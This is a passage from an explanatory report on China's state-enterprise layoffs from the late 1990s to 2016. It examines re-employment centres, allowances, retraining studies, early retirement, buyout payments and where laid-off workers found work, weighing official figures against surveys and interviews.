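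Solinger cites a different breakdown for the same year, in which the central government paid 47.4 per cent of the cost, local governments 24.5 per cent and social sources 14 per cent. That leaves about 14 per cent for enterprises, compared with nearly a third in the other breakdown. Government budgets covered more than half of the cost in both.

### Who received the allowance

The allowance was small. In Wuhan the standard payment in autumn 2000 was 280 yuan a month, when the local poverty line was 195 yuan. The economist Hu Angang calculated that the average allowance nationwide in 1997 was 15 per cent of the average wage.

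Many laid-off workers did not receive even that. Solinger interviewed about 50 people who were working on the streets of Wuhan in September 1999 and September 2000, and hardly any of them got the full amount. One woman who was entitled to 120 yuan received 102.30. Several others got nothing or were paid only for a while. Another worker, who lost her post in 1995, waited three years for her laid-off certificate.

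According to official statistics, 90 per cent of laid-off workers were receiving their allowance at the end of 1999. Solinger objects that this figure covers only people with official laid-off status, and so leaves out workers whose enterprises could not pay and had therefore not registered them. A union official in Wuhan told her that in autumn 2000 the city had about 400,000 people who were laid off, idle at their workplace or attached to an enterprise that had stopped production, and that only 76,000 of them, or 19 per cent, had been assigned to a centre. Both figures could be accurate, because the Wuhan figure includes people without work whom the state did not recognise as laid off.

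Two surveys often cited as evidence that the centres failed describe the situation before the 1998 order. In a 1997 national study of state enterprises, most laid-off workers had not entered a centre and as many as half got no allowance. The provincial trade union in Hubei province sampled nearly 2,500 workers in ten cities and found that 36 per cent received the allowance, a result published in a labour journal in mid-1998. The compulsory system probably did better, since the official non-compliance rate for 1998 was 22.1 per cent.

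The trade union federation looked into the gaps in 2000 and found three causes. Some enterprises that could not pay their share never told workers about the policy. Some workers stayed away because they feared losing everything when the three years ran out. Many local governments could not have paid their share if everyone had joined, so they limited how many could enter.

The centres' total budget also appears to have been too small. The government reported that they had raised 15.9 billion yuan for 1998. State enterprises had 5.95 million laid-off workers on their books at the end of that year, and more than that had passed through during the year. Divided among the year-end number alone, the money came to roughly 220 yuan per person per month, which would not have covered an allowance at Wuhan's later rate, even before insurance contributions and training.

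Many enterprises and centres also failed to make the insurance contributions they owed. This was a problem because the pension was the main reason workers kept their ties to their old enterprise. In early 2000 the State Council ordered officials to use legal and administrative pressure, and media exposure, against firms that refused to contribute, paid too little or falsified their reports.

### Ways round the time limit

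The government intended the centres to move people from nominal jobs to official unemployment within three years. Many enterprises, local governments and workers avoided the move to official unemployment.

Some enterprises used rotating layoffs. Shortly before a group's trusteeship ran out, the enterprise called those workers back and laid off the same number of other employees. Nobody reached the limit, and the enterprise avoided a confrontation, but its workforce did not shrink. Most local governments were also reluctant to enforce the penalties. Dalian, the richest city in the north-east, was one of the exceptions. It cut or stopped the allowances of people who refused job offers without a good reason.

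By one estimate that Gu cites, the centres placed 50 to 60 per cent of laid-off workers, but most of those placed kept their contract with their old enterprise. Many new employers liked this arrangement because they could hire people on probation for a few months without a contract or insurance while the old enterprise went on paying for the pension. The same arrangement existed in hidden employment, which did not go through a centre.

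Shanghai and Qingdao used a compromise for older workers called the "social insurance reservation agreement". Workers gave up their employment relationship with the enterprise, which continued to pay all or part of their insurance contributions. Gu sees this as a gain for both sides, since workers could take private jobs without losing their pensions and enterprises avoided large severance payments. But the arrangement depended on the enterprise surviving and being able to pay.

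### Did retraining work?

Few laid-off workers took retraining courses. A Chinese investigation in late 1997 found that 3.5 per cent were in training, and most of the others said they could not afford it even at half price. In Wuhan, the materials for a cookery course cost at least 380 yuan, more than a month's allowance. Solinger's Chinese sources also complained that courses were often unrelated to the jobs on offer.

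The best evidence on the effects of training comes from Shenyang, a centre of heavy industry in the north-east, and Wuhan, in central China. *Has Training Helped Employ Xiagang in China* (Bidani, Goh and O'Leary, 2002), a report for the World Bank, used surveys from 1998 to 2000 of more than 2,000 workers to compare laid-off workers who had trained with others who had not.

The researchers could not assign people to training at random, so they used two methods to make the trained and untrained groups comparable. Regression estimates the effect of training while holding constant the characteristics that the survey recorded. Propensity score matching uses those characteristics to estimate how likely each person was to take a course, then compares trained and untrained people with similar likelihoods. Both methods gave nearly the same results.

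A year after training, trained workers in Wuhan were about 8 percentage points more likely to have a job than similar untrained workers, while those in Shenyang were about 6 points less likely. Among people who found work, training made no difference to earnings in either city.

*Evaluating Job Training in Two Chinese Cities* (Bidani, Goh and colleagues, 2005), a later paper from the same project, again found that training helped people into work in Wuhan, but found almost no effect on employment in Shenyang. It also found that training raised earnings in Shenyang but not in Wuhan. The researchers left earnings out of the 2009 journal version on a referee's advice. The employment benefit in Wuhan is therefore the most stable finding. The harm in Shenyang is doubtful, and the effect on earnings is uncertain.

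The difference between the cities probably has a lot to do with the jobs available, since a short course in cooking or repairs is more useful where restaurants and repair shops are hiring. According to Solinger, Wuhan's state industry was hardly stronger than Shenyang's, but Wuhan was a trading city on the Yangtze with much busier shops, markets and services, and its planners steered laid-off workers towards those services. Shenyang had the weakest industry and the least active markets of the three cities she compared, and its leaders concentrated on merging large plants and giving laid-off workers special concessions.

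A weak job market explains why training would do nothing in Shenyang, but not why it would make people less likely to find work. Trainees may have stopped looking for work during the course and missed the few jobs that came up. Trainees and non-trainees may also have differed in ways the survey did not record. If Shenyang's officials sent the workers least likely to find jobs on courses, training would look harmful there. If the most motivated workers in Wuhan were the ones willing to pay for a course, training would look better than it was. Regression and matching give similar results, but they cannot rule out such differences because both adjust only for characteristics the survey recorded.

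The method also cannot show whether training increased the total number of jobs. If a trained worker in Wuhan got a job that an untrained worker would otherwise have got, that would count as a success in the study, even though just as many people were out of work.

### What counted as re-employment

The government reported much better results than these. Lee and Warner cite an official paper saying that state enterprises laid off 25.5 million people from 1998 to 2001 and that 16.8 million of them, about two-thirds, found new work. They also cite an official figure for the first half of 2001, when only 11.1 per cent of 7.69 million laid-off state workers found a job, down 4.9 percentage points from a year before. That is about 850,000 people in six months, and at that pace it would have taken almost ten years to place 16.8 million. The two figures can both be right only if placements were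 much faster in the first years, or if the larger total includes people who left the laid-off rolls without really getting a new job.

A June 1998 report in Wuhan's city newspaper shows how insecure placements could be. The textile trade's joint centre had 10,000 laid-off workers, of whom about 400 had found new jobs. They worked for 100 employers, none of which had signed a formal contract or taken over the workers' social insurance. Of all the workers the centre had placed, 44 per cent soon lost their new job for reasons unrelated to their performance.

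Workers interviewed by Solinger gave similar accounts. A former shoe-factory worker had entered a centre and signed a contract a year and a half earlier, but had since received no money, no training and no job offer. Another said that her centre could not possibly help so many people. A woman who would have counted as re-employed washed dishes for 12 hours a day and earned 300 yuan a month, barely more than the standard allowance.

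These interviews cannot show how common such cases were. For *Labor In Limbo* (2000), an earlier paper on Wuhan, Solinger interviewed 30 unemployed workers. Friends introduced her to 12, and she met the other 18 by chance while they were working as taxi drivers, street traders or cleaners. She accepts that people working on the street were probably worse off than most, and that conditions in Wuhan may have been worse than in cities such as Tianjin. Her evidence shows that workers could be registered with a centre without getting any help from it, and that official figures did not separate lasting jobs from a few weeks of casual work. It does not provide an accurate re-employment rate to compare with the government's.

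The manager of one of Wuhan's district labour exchanges said that the state had set up the centres, labour markets and relief payments to keep people from going hungry. The centres did better at this than at finding people jobs, at least for workers who were allowed in and whose enterprise could pay.

### Closing the centres

The government had always described the centres as temporary. In August 1999 the labour minister, Zhang Zuoji, outlined a plan to close them gradually from 2004, after which enterprises would dismiss workers straight into the labour market. Guangdong, which had a strong private sector, moved first. From November 1999 its state enterprises ended contracts directly and paid severance, and the province planned to close its remaining centres by 2003.

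By mid-2000 the government had announced that it would set up no new centres, and from 2001 newly dismissed workers no longer entered the centres. Solinger wondered whether officials believed the programme was succeeding or wanted to end a hopeless one. Cost may also have mattered, since government budgets were paying more than half of it instead of the intended third.

People already in the centres could stay until their term ended. On 10 March 2005 the labour and finance ministries ordered local governments to merge the basic living allowance into unemployment insurance within a year, and in April the labour minister declared the mass layoffs finished. According to China Labour Bulletin's *Subsistence living for millions of former state workers* (2005), those who had not found work could draw unemployment insurance for up to two years and then apply for the minimum livelihood guarantee,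 the same means-tested benefit as any other poor city household. The article treats all 21.88 million people on that benefit in June 2005 as former state workers, which cannot be right, and nobody seems to have counted how many of them had been through a centre.

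## Early retirement and buyouts, from 1997 to the coal and steel cuts of 2016

Re-employment service centres put off the end of a state job for up to three years. Enterprises could end the job sooner through early retirement or a buyout, neither of which depended on the worker finding another job. Early retirement protected people fairly well, because nearly all early retirees received their pensions. Buyouts were quick, but the payment was often too small to cover the pension and health contributions the worker now had to pay alone.

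### Four ways to leave

Workers who took early retirement drew a pension at once, usually for life. Those in internal retirement stopped working but stayed on the enterprise's books at reduced pay until their ordinary pension began. The State Council's 1993 rules on surplus staff allowed internal retirement for workers within five years of pension age. In a buyout, the enterprise made a single payment and permanently ended its ties with the worker. Under a fourth arrangement, the social insurance reservation agreement used in Shanghai and Qingdao, the old employer kept paying contributions.

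| Way of leaving | What the worker received | Who paid | Tie to the enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early retirement | A pension at once | Pension fund | Ended |
| Internal retirement | Reduced pay until pension age | Enterprise | Kept |
| Buyout | One payment | Enterprise | Ended |
| Reservation agreement | Insurance contributions, in full or in part | Enterprise | Ended except for insurance |

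The State Council (1978) had set pension ages before the reforms. Men retired at 60, women in office and managerial posts at 55 and women in manual jobs at 50.

Internal retirement was only as secure as the enterprise that offered it. Workers at a bankrupt ferroalloy plant in Liaoyang, in Liaoning province, called it "false retirement" in an open letter cited in Human Rights Watch's *Protest in the Northeast* (2002), a report on labour unrest in three cities. They were due 182 yuan a month, but it was unclear for how long. Women over 45 and men over 55 still had no written copy of their retirement terms, and the plant had stopped paying pension and medical premiums in 1995.

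Early retirement was common well before the party congress of 1997. *城市隐性失业公开化的对策研究* (Liu Lijuan and Zhuang Weimin, 刘荔娟 and 庄卫民, 1998), a study of hidden unemployment in cities, reports that when Qingdao's enterprises shed surplus staff in the first half of 1994, early retirement made up 48.2 per cent of cases, leave 37.3 per cent and unpaid leave with the post kept open 14.5 per cent. In Shanghai, which had more other posts to offer, only 12 per cent of laid-off workers in 1996 had retired early or were waiting to retire, while 46 per cent had moved to another post.

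### What the law required

Chinese rules called severance pay "economic compensation". *国有企业有偿解除劳动关系的经济补偿金问题* (Zheng Lingmin 郑玲敏, 2007), a study of severance in state enterprises, traces the formula for calculating it to the 1986 labour contract rules. Under those rules, an enterprise that could no longer pay the agreed wage owed a departing worker one month's basic pay for each year of service, up to twelve months. The 1993 rules on surplus staff repeated this formula.

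A fuller set of rules took effect with the Labour Law in January 1995. Lehman Law's *Economic Compensatory Measures for Violation and Dissolution of Labor Contract* (1995) gives them in English. The rules kept compensation at one month's pay per year of service but based it on the average monthly wage, including bonuses and allowances, instead of basic pay. An enterprise that did not pay owed an extra 50 per cent.

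The rules also limited compensation to 12 months' pay for workers who agreed to leave, but the English text sets no limit for workers dismissed because the enterprise was close to bankruptcy or in serious difficulty. A worker with 20 years' service would get 12 months' pay for agreeing to leave and 20 months' pay for being dismissed, which gave a struggling enterprise a reason to get workers to sign agreements. Zheng reads the limit as covering both cases, so managers may not have known of the difference.

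Workers in some bankrupt firms could claim more. A 1994 circular covering 18 trial cities, including Shanghai and Tianjin, granted three times the average annual wage to those who left to find work without the state's help. A 2000 circular gave the same multiple to workers at exhausted mines.

No law dealt specifically with mass buyouts, so enterprises chose among these rules. Some calculated the payment from basic pay, some from average pay in the enterprise or the city, and some from the local minimum wage. Enterprises had to pay from their production budgets and could not use their welfare funds. The most profitable employers could therefore afford the largest payments, and workers in failing factories, who had the poorest prospects, got the smallest.

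### How much people received

The oil industry made the largest payments covered here. Its biggest company, the China National Petroleum Corporation, allowed its subsidiaries to pay up to about two and a half months' average wages per year of service. *Chinese Oil Country Simmers*, a 2002 press report on the Wei Jingsheng Foundation's website, gives the rates at Daqing, the north-eastern oilfield that Mao had held up as a model for industry. The last column below shows the total for 20 years of service, and dollar amounts are converted at 8.3 yuan to the dollar.

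| Employer | Payment per year of service (yuan) | Payment for 20 years (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger Platform coal mine, Fushun, 2000 | about 1,800 | about 36,500 |
| Sichuan oil administration, 1999 | 2,600 | 52,000 |
| Sichuan oil administration, from October 2000 | 4,200 | 84,000 |
| Daqing oilfield, November 2000 | about 3,100 to 4,150 | about 62,000 to 83,000 |
| Xinjiang refinery, 2000 | 4,500 | 90,000 |

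Human Rights Watch reports that buyouts at Daqing were at most around 100,000 yuan. A witness in China Labour Bulletin's *Daqing Oilfield Workers' Struggle (1)* (2002), a set of telephone interviews, said that some people got a little over 100,000 yuan and others only tens of thousands.

The Xinjiang figure comes from Xiao Yishan, a refinery worker whose account appears in AsiaNews' *Ordinary stories about extraordinary injustice inflicted by state corporations on employees* (2008). She later heard that other oilfields had paid 12,000 yuan a year. Under the company's formula, that would require an average monthly wage of at least 4,800 yuan, almost three times the wage implied by the 4,200 yuan figure for Sichuan. She may have heard an exaggerated figure, or the company may have made exceptions.

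Ordinary factories paid far less. Bi Xiangyang (毕向阳, 2005) surveyed 976 people in two north-eastern cities in 2003 and 2004 for *制度与参与*, a study of who kept up their pension contributions. All had lost jobs in state or collective enterprises and none had formally retired. About a third had taken a buyout, averaging 8,340 yuan. Half of them got less than 7,000 yuan, a quarter got less than 4,000, and only a tenth got more than 15,000. Most people in the sample had started work between 17 and 21, and the average age at job loss was about 36, so 7,000 yuan comes to very roughly 400 yuan per year of service, about a tenth of the rate in the oilfields.

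The survey covered districts where laid-off workers were concentrated and did not draw a strict random sample, so it probably describes poorer neighbourhoods better than whole cities. Still, years of service explained only 7 per cent of the variation in payments, even though the Chinese name for a buyout means "buying out years of service". The standard each enterprise set mattered much more.

Payments at the Liaoyang plant varied widely by legal category. According to official figures, by March 2002 the city government had paid 9.9 million yuan in resettlement allowances to 664 people, an average of about 14,900 yuan each, and 2.4 million yuan in economic compensation to 622 people, an average of about 3,900 yuan each.

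### A worked example

A worker aged 45 with 20 years at Daqing would have received between 62,000 and 83,000 yuan. The worker had to pay insurance contributions out of that sum until pension age. According to China Labour Bulletin's *CLB Press Release on Daqing Oilfield Workers' Protests* (2002), the contribution was 2,600 yuan a year under the original agreement, 3,600 in 2001 and 4,600 in 2002. The company also stopped paying a heating subsidy of 3,000 yuan a year that it had promised to continue. The table shows the total the worker would owe if each contribution rate stayed the same until pension age.

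| Yearly cost | Woman in a manual job, to 50 | Woman in an office job, to 55 | Man, to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 yuan (original terms) | 13,000 | 26,000 | 39,000 |
| 3,600 yuan (2001) | 18,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| 4,600 yuan (2002) | 23,000 | 46,000 | 69,000 |
| 7,600 yuan (2002, with heating) | 38,000 | 76,000 | 114,000 |

On the original terms, a man of 45 would have had 23,000 to 44,000 yuan left after paying his contributions. At the 2002 rate, he would have ended up between 7,000 yuan short and 14,000 yuan ahead, with 15 years to go before his pension. If he also paid for heating, he would have been 31,000 to 52,000 yuan short. A woman in a manual job could have paid everything and kept at least 24,000 yuan. The deal was therefore tolerable for someone five years from a pension but very poor for someone 15 years away.

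Estimates of the increase vary. Human Rights Watch puts it at 46 per cent, which would make the yearly charge about 3,800 yuan and the man's total 57,000. That would still use up most or nearly all of his payment.

A reservation agreement under which the employer kept paying this man's contributions in full would have saved him between 39,000 and 69,000 yuan.

Ordinary factory workers in the north-east were much worse off. The median buyout of 7,000 yuan would have covered less than three years of contributions even at Daqing's original rate, though contributions may have been lower in other cities. Families in Bi's survey lived on an average of 218 yuan per person a month, so the buyout equalled about eleven months' income for a family of three.

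Health insurance in old age was a further cost. In 2004 the government of Chongqing, a large city in the south-west, set a charge for this insurance for laid-off workers who had left the centres within five years of pension age or after 30 years' service (重庆市人民政府办公厅, 2004). The charge was 1,000 yuan for each remaining year of life up to 72, or 12,000 yuan for a man of 60. In 2008 the government raised it to 1,750 yuan a year, or at least 29,750 yuan per person, partly because people were living longer (重庆市人民政府办公厅, 2008). That minimum was more than four times the median buyout in the north-east.

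### Pressure to sign, and regret

PetroChina, its Daqing subsidiary and the city government all said that workers had signed voluntarily, but workers disputed this. A woman who had used her payment to open a shop told Human Rights Watch that the message was "take the money now or you'll get nothing later on". Protesters also complained that the subsidiary had never consulted the workers' congress, the elected body that by law had a say in such decisions. Xiao, at the Xinjiang refinery, said her boss telephoned while she was on maternity leave and told her to return at once or lose her job without payment.

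These accounts come largely from people in dispute with their employers. But a Daqing taxi driver who refused to support the protests also told Human Rights Watch that the workers "didn't really have any choice but to sign", though he added that they had got a lot of money. His remark is compatible with the company's statement, because workers could sign freely in the legal sense and still have no real alternative.

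According to Human Rights Watch, most Daqing workers objected mainly to the company changing the terms. They had understood that they would be treated like retained staff at pension age, but their contributions later rose and they lost their heating subsidy. Tens of thousands of them protested in March 2002. At Huabei, an oilfield in Hebei province, more than 2,000 bought-out workers demanded medical insurance, according to China Labour Bulletin (2002).

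Some people regretted signing because they found no other work. *Leaner Factories, Fewer Workers*, another 2002 press report on the Wei Jingsheng Foundation's site, quotes Xiao, a woman in her thirties who took Daqing's buyout in December 2000. She had been out of work ever since, as had most of the others, according to the report. She found it especially unfair that her old company was hiring again. By her account, it took on 60,000 to 80,000 people after the buyouts, but none of the workers it had let go.

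### The case for buyouts

Buyouts moved workers out much faster than the centres did. Daqing's oil company issued its buyout terms in early November 2000, and more than 50,000 people had signed by the end of the year. The Tiger Platform mine shed 24,000 of its 30,000 workers in 2000.

Some economists also saw buyouts as a fair way to settle what the state owed its workers. Wu Youxi (吴幼喜, 1995), in *全民职工身份退出的市场缺口分析*, argued that state workers had personal property rights, including lifetime employment and a claim on the enterprise's surplus, and that the state had never paid them in full. Workers held on to their status because they could not exchange it for what it was worth, and a buyout gave it a price. This argument supports compensation in principle, but it counts against the buyouts most workers got. If the payment settled a debt built up over years of work, it should have depended mainly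 on those years, but in Bi's survey it hardly did.

Local governments also expected workers to start businesses with the money. Human Rights Watch reports that many Daqing workers followed this official advice and their businesses soon failed. The woman with the shop did not complain of poverty, but she is a single case. New shops had few customers because oil was the city's main employer and tens of thousands of people had lost their wages at once.

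The best evidence for buyouts concerns pensions. Among people in Bi's survey who were responsible for their own pension contributions, 55.6 per cent of those with a buyout were paying them, against 24.4 per cent of those without. After Bi controlled for age, sex, household income, unemployment benefit and earlier pension cover, the odds of contributing (the number who paid for each one who did not) were still 2.6 times as high among people with a buyout.

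The money may have helped, but Bi also treats a buyout as a sign that the enterprise had gone through reform and could afford to pay. Some workers without a buyout belonged to factories that had stopped production without going bankrupt, and they could get neither compensation nor unemployment benefit. A buyout was clearly better than that. Yet 44 per cent of bought-out workers had stopped paying into a pension or never started, and interviewees often said that the buyout did not cover the premiums. Among non-payers of all kinds, 76.1 per cent said that they could not afford to contribute, and nine in ten thought a pension necessary.

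### What early retirement did

The survey of five large cities that Giles used recorded what support people could get after losing a job against their will, up to late 2001. Early retirement was the most common form for people from state enterprises, covering 39.1 per cent of men's spells out of work and 59.8 per cent of women's. Another 23.8 per cent of the men's spells and 17.2 per cent of the women's brought no formal support. In the private sector, where early retirement was rare, the share without formal support was over 60 per cent for both sexes.

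Most early retirees received their pensions. In a labour ministry survey of 66 cities in 2002, 96.4 per cent of retired women aged 45 to 49 and 93.9 per cent of retired men aged 50 to 54 were receiving one, while only 27.9 per cent of laid-off workers were receiving their benefits. A smaller survey of 14 cities in 2004 found lower pension coverage, just over 89 per cent in both groups. The pension figures in both surveys cover only people who described themselves as retired. Workers in internal retirement whose enterprise had stopped paying them may have called themselves laid off or unemployed instead. If so, the figures overstate how secure retirement was.

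The 2002 survey also shows how early people stopped working.

| Age | Men in the labour force (%) | Men retired (%) | Women in the labour force (%) | Women retired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 83.1 | 1.6 | 66.3 | 2.6 |
| 45–49 | 81.2 | 3.1 | 51.1 | 20.5 |
| 50–54 | 68.1 | 13.8 | 25.9 | 62.1 |
| 55–59 | 44.6 | 43.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |

Women's participation fell by 15 points between their early and late forties, before even manual workers had reached pension age. Men's fell by 13 points in their early fifties. The table compares people of different ages in a single year and does not follow anyone over time. Some decline with age would have happened anyway, but the rise in retirement, excluding retired people who still worked, is large enough to explain nearly all of the women's fall and about two-thirds of the men's. Layoffs probably explain much of the rest.

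An early retiree could take a private job and keep the full pension. About a fifth of retired women in their late forties and almost a quarter of retired men in their early fifties were working. Still, Giles found that early retirees went back to work less often than anyone else who had lost a job. A secure income let them stop working, and many had grandchildren or elderly parents to look after.

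Giles thinks pensions explain more of older women's departure from work than discrimination, which researchers had often blamed. Part of his evidence comes from a separate household survey, in which employment among women over 45 began to rise again from 2004, after the offers of the restructuring years had ended. He takes this as a sign that the women who left earlier were responding to unusually generous pensions, and that older women had not changed their retirement behaviour for good. However, as he notes, the economy was also improving after 2002, and this may have drawn older women back to work whatever the pension rules. He calls the evidence early, and it does not separate the two causes. Discrimination could also have affected which women enterprises asked to retire.

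### The coal and steel cuts of 2016

The government returned to early retirement when it planned the next large round of state layoffs. By 2016 the coal and steel industries could produce far more than they could sell, and many state firms had become what officials called "zombies", which produced nothing but kept staff on the books to avoid unemployment. According to *Here's Why China Laying Off 1.8 Million Workers Is Actually Good News* (Nie and Cianciolo, 2016), officials announced a plan at the end of February to remove 150 million tonnes of steel capacity and 500 million tonnes of coal capacity over three to five years. The plan would cut about 1.3 million coal jobs and 500,000 steel jobs, roughly 15 per cent of the two workforces. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that layoffs across all industries might total five to six million.

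This time the central government set aside money before the cuts began, creating a fund of $15.3 billion (about 100 billion yuan) to move and retrain workers. Divided among 1.8 million people, it came to roughly $8,500 (about 55,000 yuan) each. That is eight times the median buyout in Bi's survey, though urban wages had also risen several-fold since 2003. Workers also depended less on their own employer's finances, which had strongly affected the buyouts of 2000.

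In April 2016 the labour ministry and other departments told enterprises how to use the money. The priority was to avoid sending people straight into unemployment. Enterprises were to move workers to other jobs within the group where they could, and help others find outside work or start a business. Workers within five years of pension age could choose internal retirement, with the enterprise paying their living costs and insurance contributions until the pension began. Local governments would create public-service posts for people who could not find other work.

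In March 2018 Premier Li Keqiang told the national legislature that, over the previous five years, China had removed more than 170 million tonnes of steel capacity and 800 million tonnes of coal capacity, and had resettled more than 1.1 million workers. These totals include years before the 2016 plan, so they do not show how much the plan itself achieved. The number of resettled workers was well below the 1.8 million that officials had expected to lose their jobs. It included people who moved within their enterprise group or went into internal retirement, as well as those with new employers, so it does not show how many found work elsewhere.

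## Where laid-off workers went: informal jobs, new firms and leaving work

Household surveys show where laid-off workers went in the 1990s more clearly than official counts of resettled workers do. Fewer than half had found another job by early 2000, and most of the new jobs were informal: street trade, odd jobs and service work without a contract or insurance. Many older workers, especially women, left the workforce, often because they had an early pension. Far fewer started firms, some of which did well.

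### How many found work

In the broadest survey, the National Bureau of Statistics interviewed 4,000 households in 13 cities in early 2000 for a team of Chinese and foreign economists. The team wrote a separate questionnaire for households where someone had lost a job in the previous five years. Knight (2002) reports in *The new urban poverty in China* that 11 per cent of urban workers had been laid off and that 53 per cent of those were still unemployed. From the same data, Appleton, Knight and colleagues estimated in *Labor retrenchment in China* that a laid-off worker could expect to be out of work for about four years. Unemployment lasted longer for people with poor health or little schooling and for women with young children.

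The four-year estimate is partly a projection because most of the layoffs had happened less than four years before the survey. It depends on what the researchers assumed about people who had not yet found work.

Chinese officials and trade unions produced very different figures in the same years. *Economic Informalisation by Fiat* (Solinger 2001) collects the first four figures in this table.

| Source | Date | Laid-off workers covered | Share who found work (%) |
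|---|---|---|---|
| Trade union in Hubei province | September 1997 | 3,000 from 580 firms | 47 |
| Article in an internal policy journal | June 1999 | Whole country | 27 |
| Trade union federation | August 1999 | 160 firms in 16 cities | 20–40 in most provinces |
| Official statistical report | Published 2000 | 10,000 in ten cities | 82 |
| Household survey (Knight) | Early 2000 | 13 cities | Under 50 |

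The 82 per cent includes anyone who had earned money since the layoff, however briefly. Of these, 68 per cent had held the new job for six months or less, and only 17 per cent for more than a year. So about 26 per cent of all the workers in the ten cities had kept a new job for more than six months, which is close to the 27 per cent in the internal journal. Some of those with newer jobs had probably just started and would stay longer. Still, the highest and lowest figures in the table may differ mainly because the highest includes any paid work and the lowest includes only jobs that lasted.

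Betcherman and Blunch (2008), in *The Limited Job Prospects of Displaced Workers*, followed more than 2,000 laid-off workers in two large industrial cities between 1998 and 2000. By 2000, many had left the labour force and few had found another formal-sector wage job. A large number were in informal work, which the researchers describe as an important safety net. Education clearly affected who found a job, while government job programmes had little effect, apart from some evidence that training shortened the search.

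This study returned to the same people, so it shows what happened after a layoff better than a single survey would. But it covers only two cities and stops after two years, and some participants may have found work soon afterward.

### Lost earnings

Laid-off workers lost most of their income through the months and years without a wage. Knight also reports that those who found work earned less than they would have if they had kept their jobs, and that the longer they had been out of work, the less they earned. He suggests that the minority who found jobs may have done so because they were willing to accept worse ones.

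*Worker displacement in transition economies and in China*, a review by the economist Hartmut Lehmann for IZA World of Labor, gives a milder account of pay. It reports that, except for the oldest workers, the new jobs may not have paid less than the old ones. The two findings can both be true because wages were rising for people who kept their jobs, so a laid-off worker could earn as much as before and still fall behind former colleagues.

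Lehmann also compares China with other countries that had planned economies. The share of displaced workers who found new jobs varied widely:

| Country and period | Share back in work |
|---|---|
| Estonia, early 1990s | Nearly two-thirds within six months |
| Slovenia, early 1990s | About a third within 3.7 years |
| Ukraine, 1992 and 1998–2002 | Under half within a year |
| Russia, 2003–2008 | Two-thirds within a year |

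Estonian employers shed 12 to 13 per cent of their workers a year in 1992 and 1993, yet a third of those workers had a new job within a month. Lehmann attributes this to rapid job creation and very low unemployment benefits. China's experience in the 1990s was closer to Slovenia's, where many low-skilled workers stayed unemployed for a long time or retired early. He warns that the Chinese studies use narrower data than the other studies and that their results are essentially correlations.

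### Who went back to work

The five-city survey of 2001 is the best source on why some people returned to work sooner than others, because it combined work histories with details of relatives living elsewhere. Among working-age people, 18.5 per cent of men and 26.4 per cent of women had lost a job against their will at least once.

Giles, with Albert Park and Fang Cai, used these histories to estimate the chance that someone still out of work would start a job in the next month. The formula is

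λ = exp(α + ΠZ) / (1 + exp(α + ΠZ))

where λ is the monthly chance and α depends on how long the person has been out of work. Z is a list of characteristics such as age, schooling, family and benefits, and Π holds the weight of each. The formula always gives a chance between 0 and 1. The researchers also allowed for differences between cities and years, the person's previous type of employer and the state of the industry the person had left. They then converted the monthly chance into the chance of finding work within a year.

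The table shows how much that one-year chance changes when one characteristic changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Men (%) | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a laid-off worker's allowance or unemployment benefit | −34 | No significant effect |
| 13 years of schooling instead of 12 | +5.6 | +12.5 |
| Aged 41 instead of 40 | −4.9 | −7.0 |
| Six siblings and cousins in the city instead of three | +12.2 | +12.7 |
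| Has a child aged 18 to 22 | No significant effect | +58 |
| Has a child over 28 | No significant effect | −17 |

These are proportional changes, so a 34 per cent cut would reduce a man's chance of finding work within a year from, say, 30 per cent to about 20 per cent.

The 58 per cent rise for women with a child of college age probably reflects tuition fees, which were increasing sharply. For women with a child actually in college, the rise was more than 150 per cent. That figure is less reliable than the one based on the child's age, because a mother's wage may be the reason a family can afford college. Women with children over 28 were less likely to return to work, perhaps because they were looking after grandchildren.

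Having young children made no difference in the five cities, but the 2000 survey found that women with young children stayed unemployed longer. It is hard to know which finding is right because the two surveys covered different cities and measured family circumstances differently.

Relatives seem to have helped mainly by passing on news of jobs. If they had mostly given money, laid-off workers with large families might have felt less pressure to find work. Only 2 per cent of laid-off people named family outside the household as their main support. The number of a spouse's relatives in the city made no difference. People who got job referrals from the local residents' committee were 27 to 29 per cent more likely to have work, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance.

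A man was also less likely to find work if his old industry was shrinking. When state employment in the industry fell by 5 per cent in a year, his chance of finding work fell by 1.4 per cent. Some industries lost more than 20 per cent of their state jobs in a year, which would lower the chance by about 6 per cent. Giles calls these effects severe, but being a year older lowered a man's chance by almost as much.

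### Did benefits keep people out of work?

Giles compared men with and without access to benefits and found that those with access returned to work more slowly. Appleton and colleagues looked instead at the amount of benefit people received and found that it had no effect on how long they were unemployed.

Giles points out that comparing workers by the size of their benefits can hide any tendency of larger benefits to delay their return to work. Allowances and pensions depended on previous pay, years of service and standing in the enterprise, so abler workers tended to get more, and they also tended to find jobs faster. Access to benefits depended less on the individual, because many people went without when their enterprise or local government could not pay. In the five cities, workers with more schooling were no more likely than others to have access.

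This makes the five-city estimate the better one, but it has weaknesses too. Only people without another job qualified for the allowance, so a man who found work at once might never have claimed it. Men who drew an allowance while working also had a reason to hide the job from an interviewer. Both problems would make benefits look more harmful than they were, so the true effect for men may be smaller than 34 per cent.

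A slower return to work does not prove that the benefit was a mistake, since the extra time might have helped men find better jobs. Knight found that pay fell with time out of work, which suggests that waiting did not usually lead to better pay, although people with poorer prospects may also have waited longer. The 2000 survey is a better guide to how common long-term joblessness was across urban China, because it covered 13 cities in six provinces rather than just five large cities.

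### Informal and hidden work

The trade union survey in Hubei asked re-employed workers what they did.

| Type of work | Share of re-employed workers (%) |
|---|---|
| Running a stall or other small retail trade | 60.0 |
| Odd manual jobs | 18.6 |
| Work paid by the hour, such as collecting children from school | 10.0 |
| Formal job with a contract | 6.8 |
| Seasonal work | 5.2 |

Of the laid-off workers surveyed, 47 per cent had found work, but only about 3 per cent of the whole sample had a formal job with a contract. Among those who ran stalls, 45 per cent were unlicensed pedlars who moved from place to place.

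The survey dates from September 1997, before the largest layoffs, and covers one inland province. A later trade union study that Solinger cites found a larger share of re-employed workers in wage jobs, with 51.3 per cent working for an employer and 48.7 per cent self-employed. But 59 per cent of those with an employer had temporary work, so about 21 per cent of the re-employed had a wage job that was not temporary.

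Street trades were crowded. In Wuhan, Solinger counted three people offering shoe shines for two yuan on a single block, and saw several sellers on one street offering the same pens and tights. A pedicab ride of a couple of miles cost three to five yuan. In autumn 2000, one driver told her he had 26,000 competitors in the city. He couldn't have known the exact number, but many of the pedicabs were empty.

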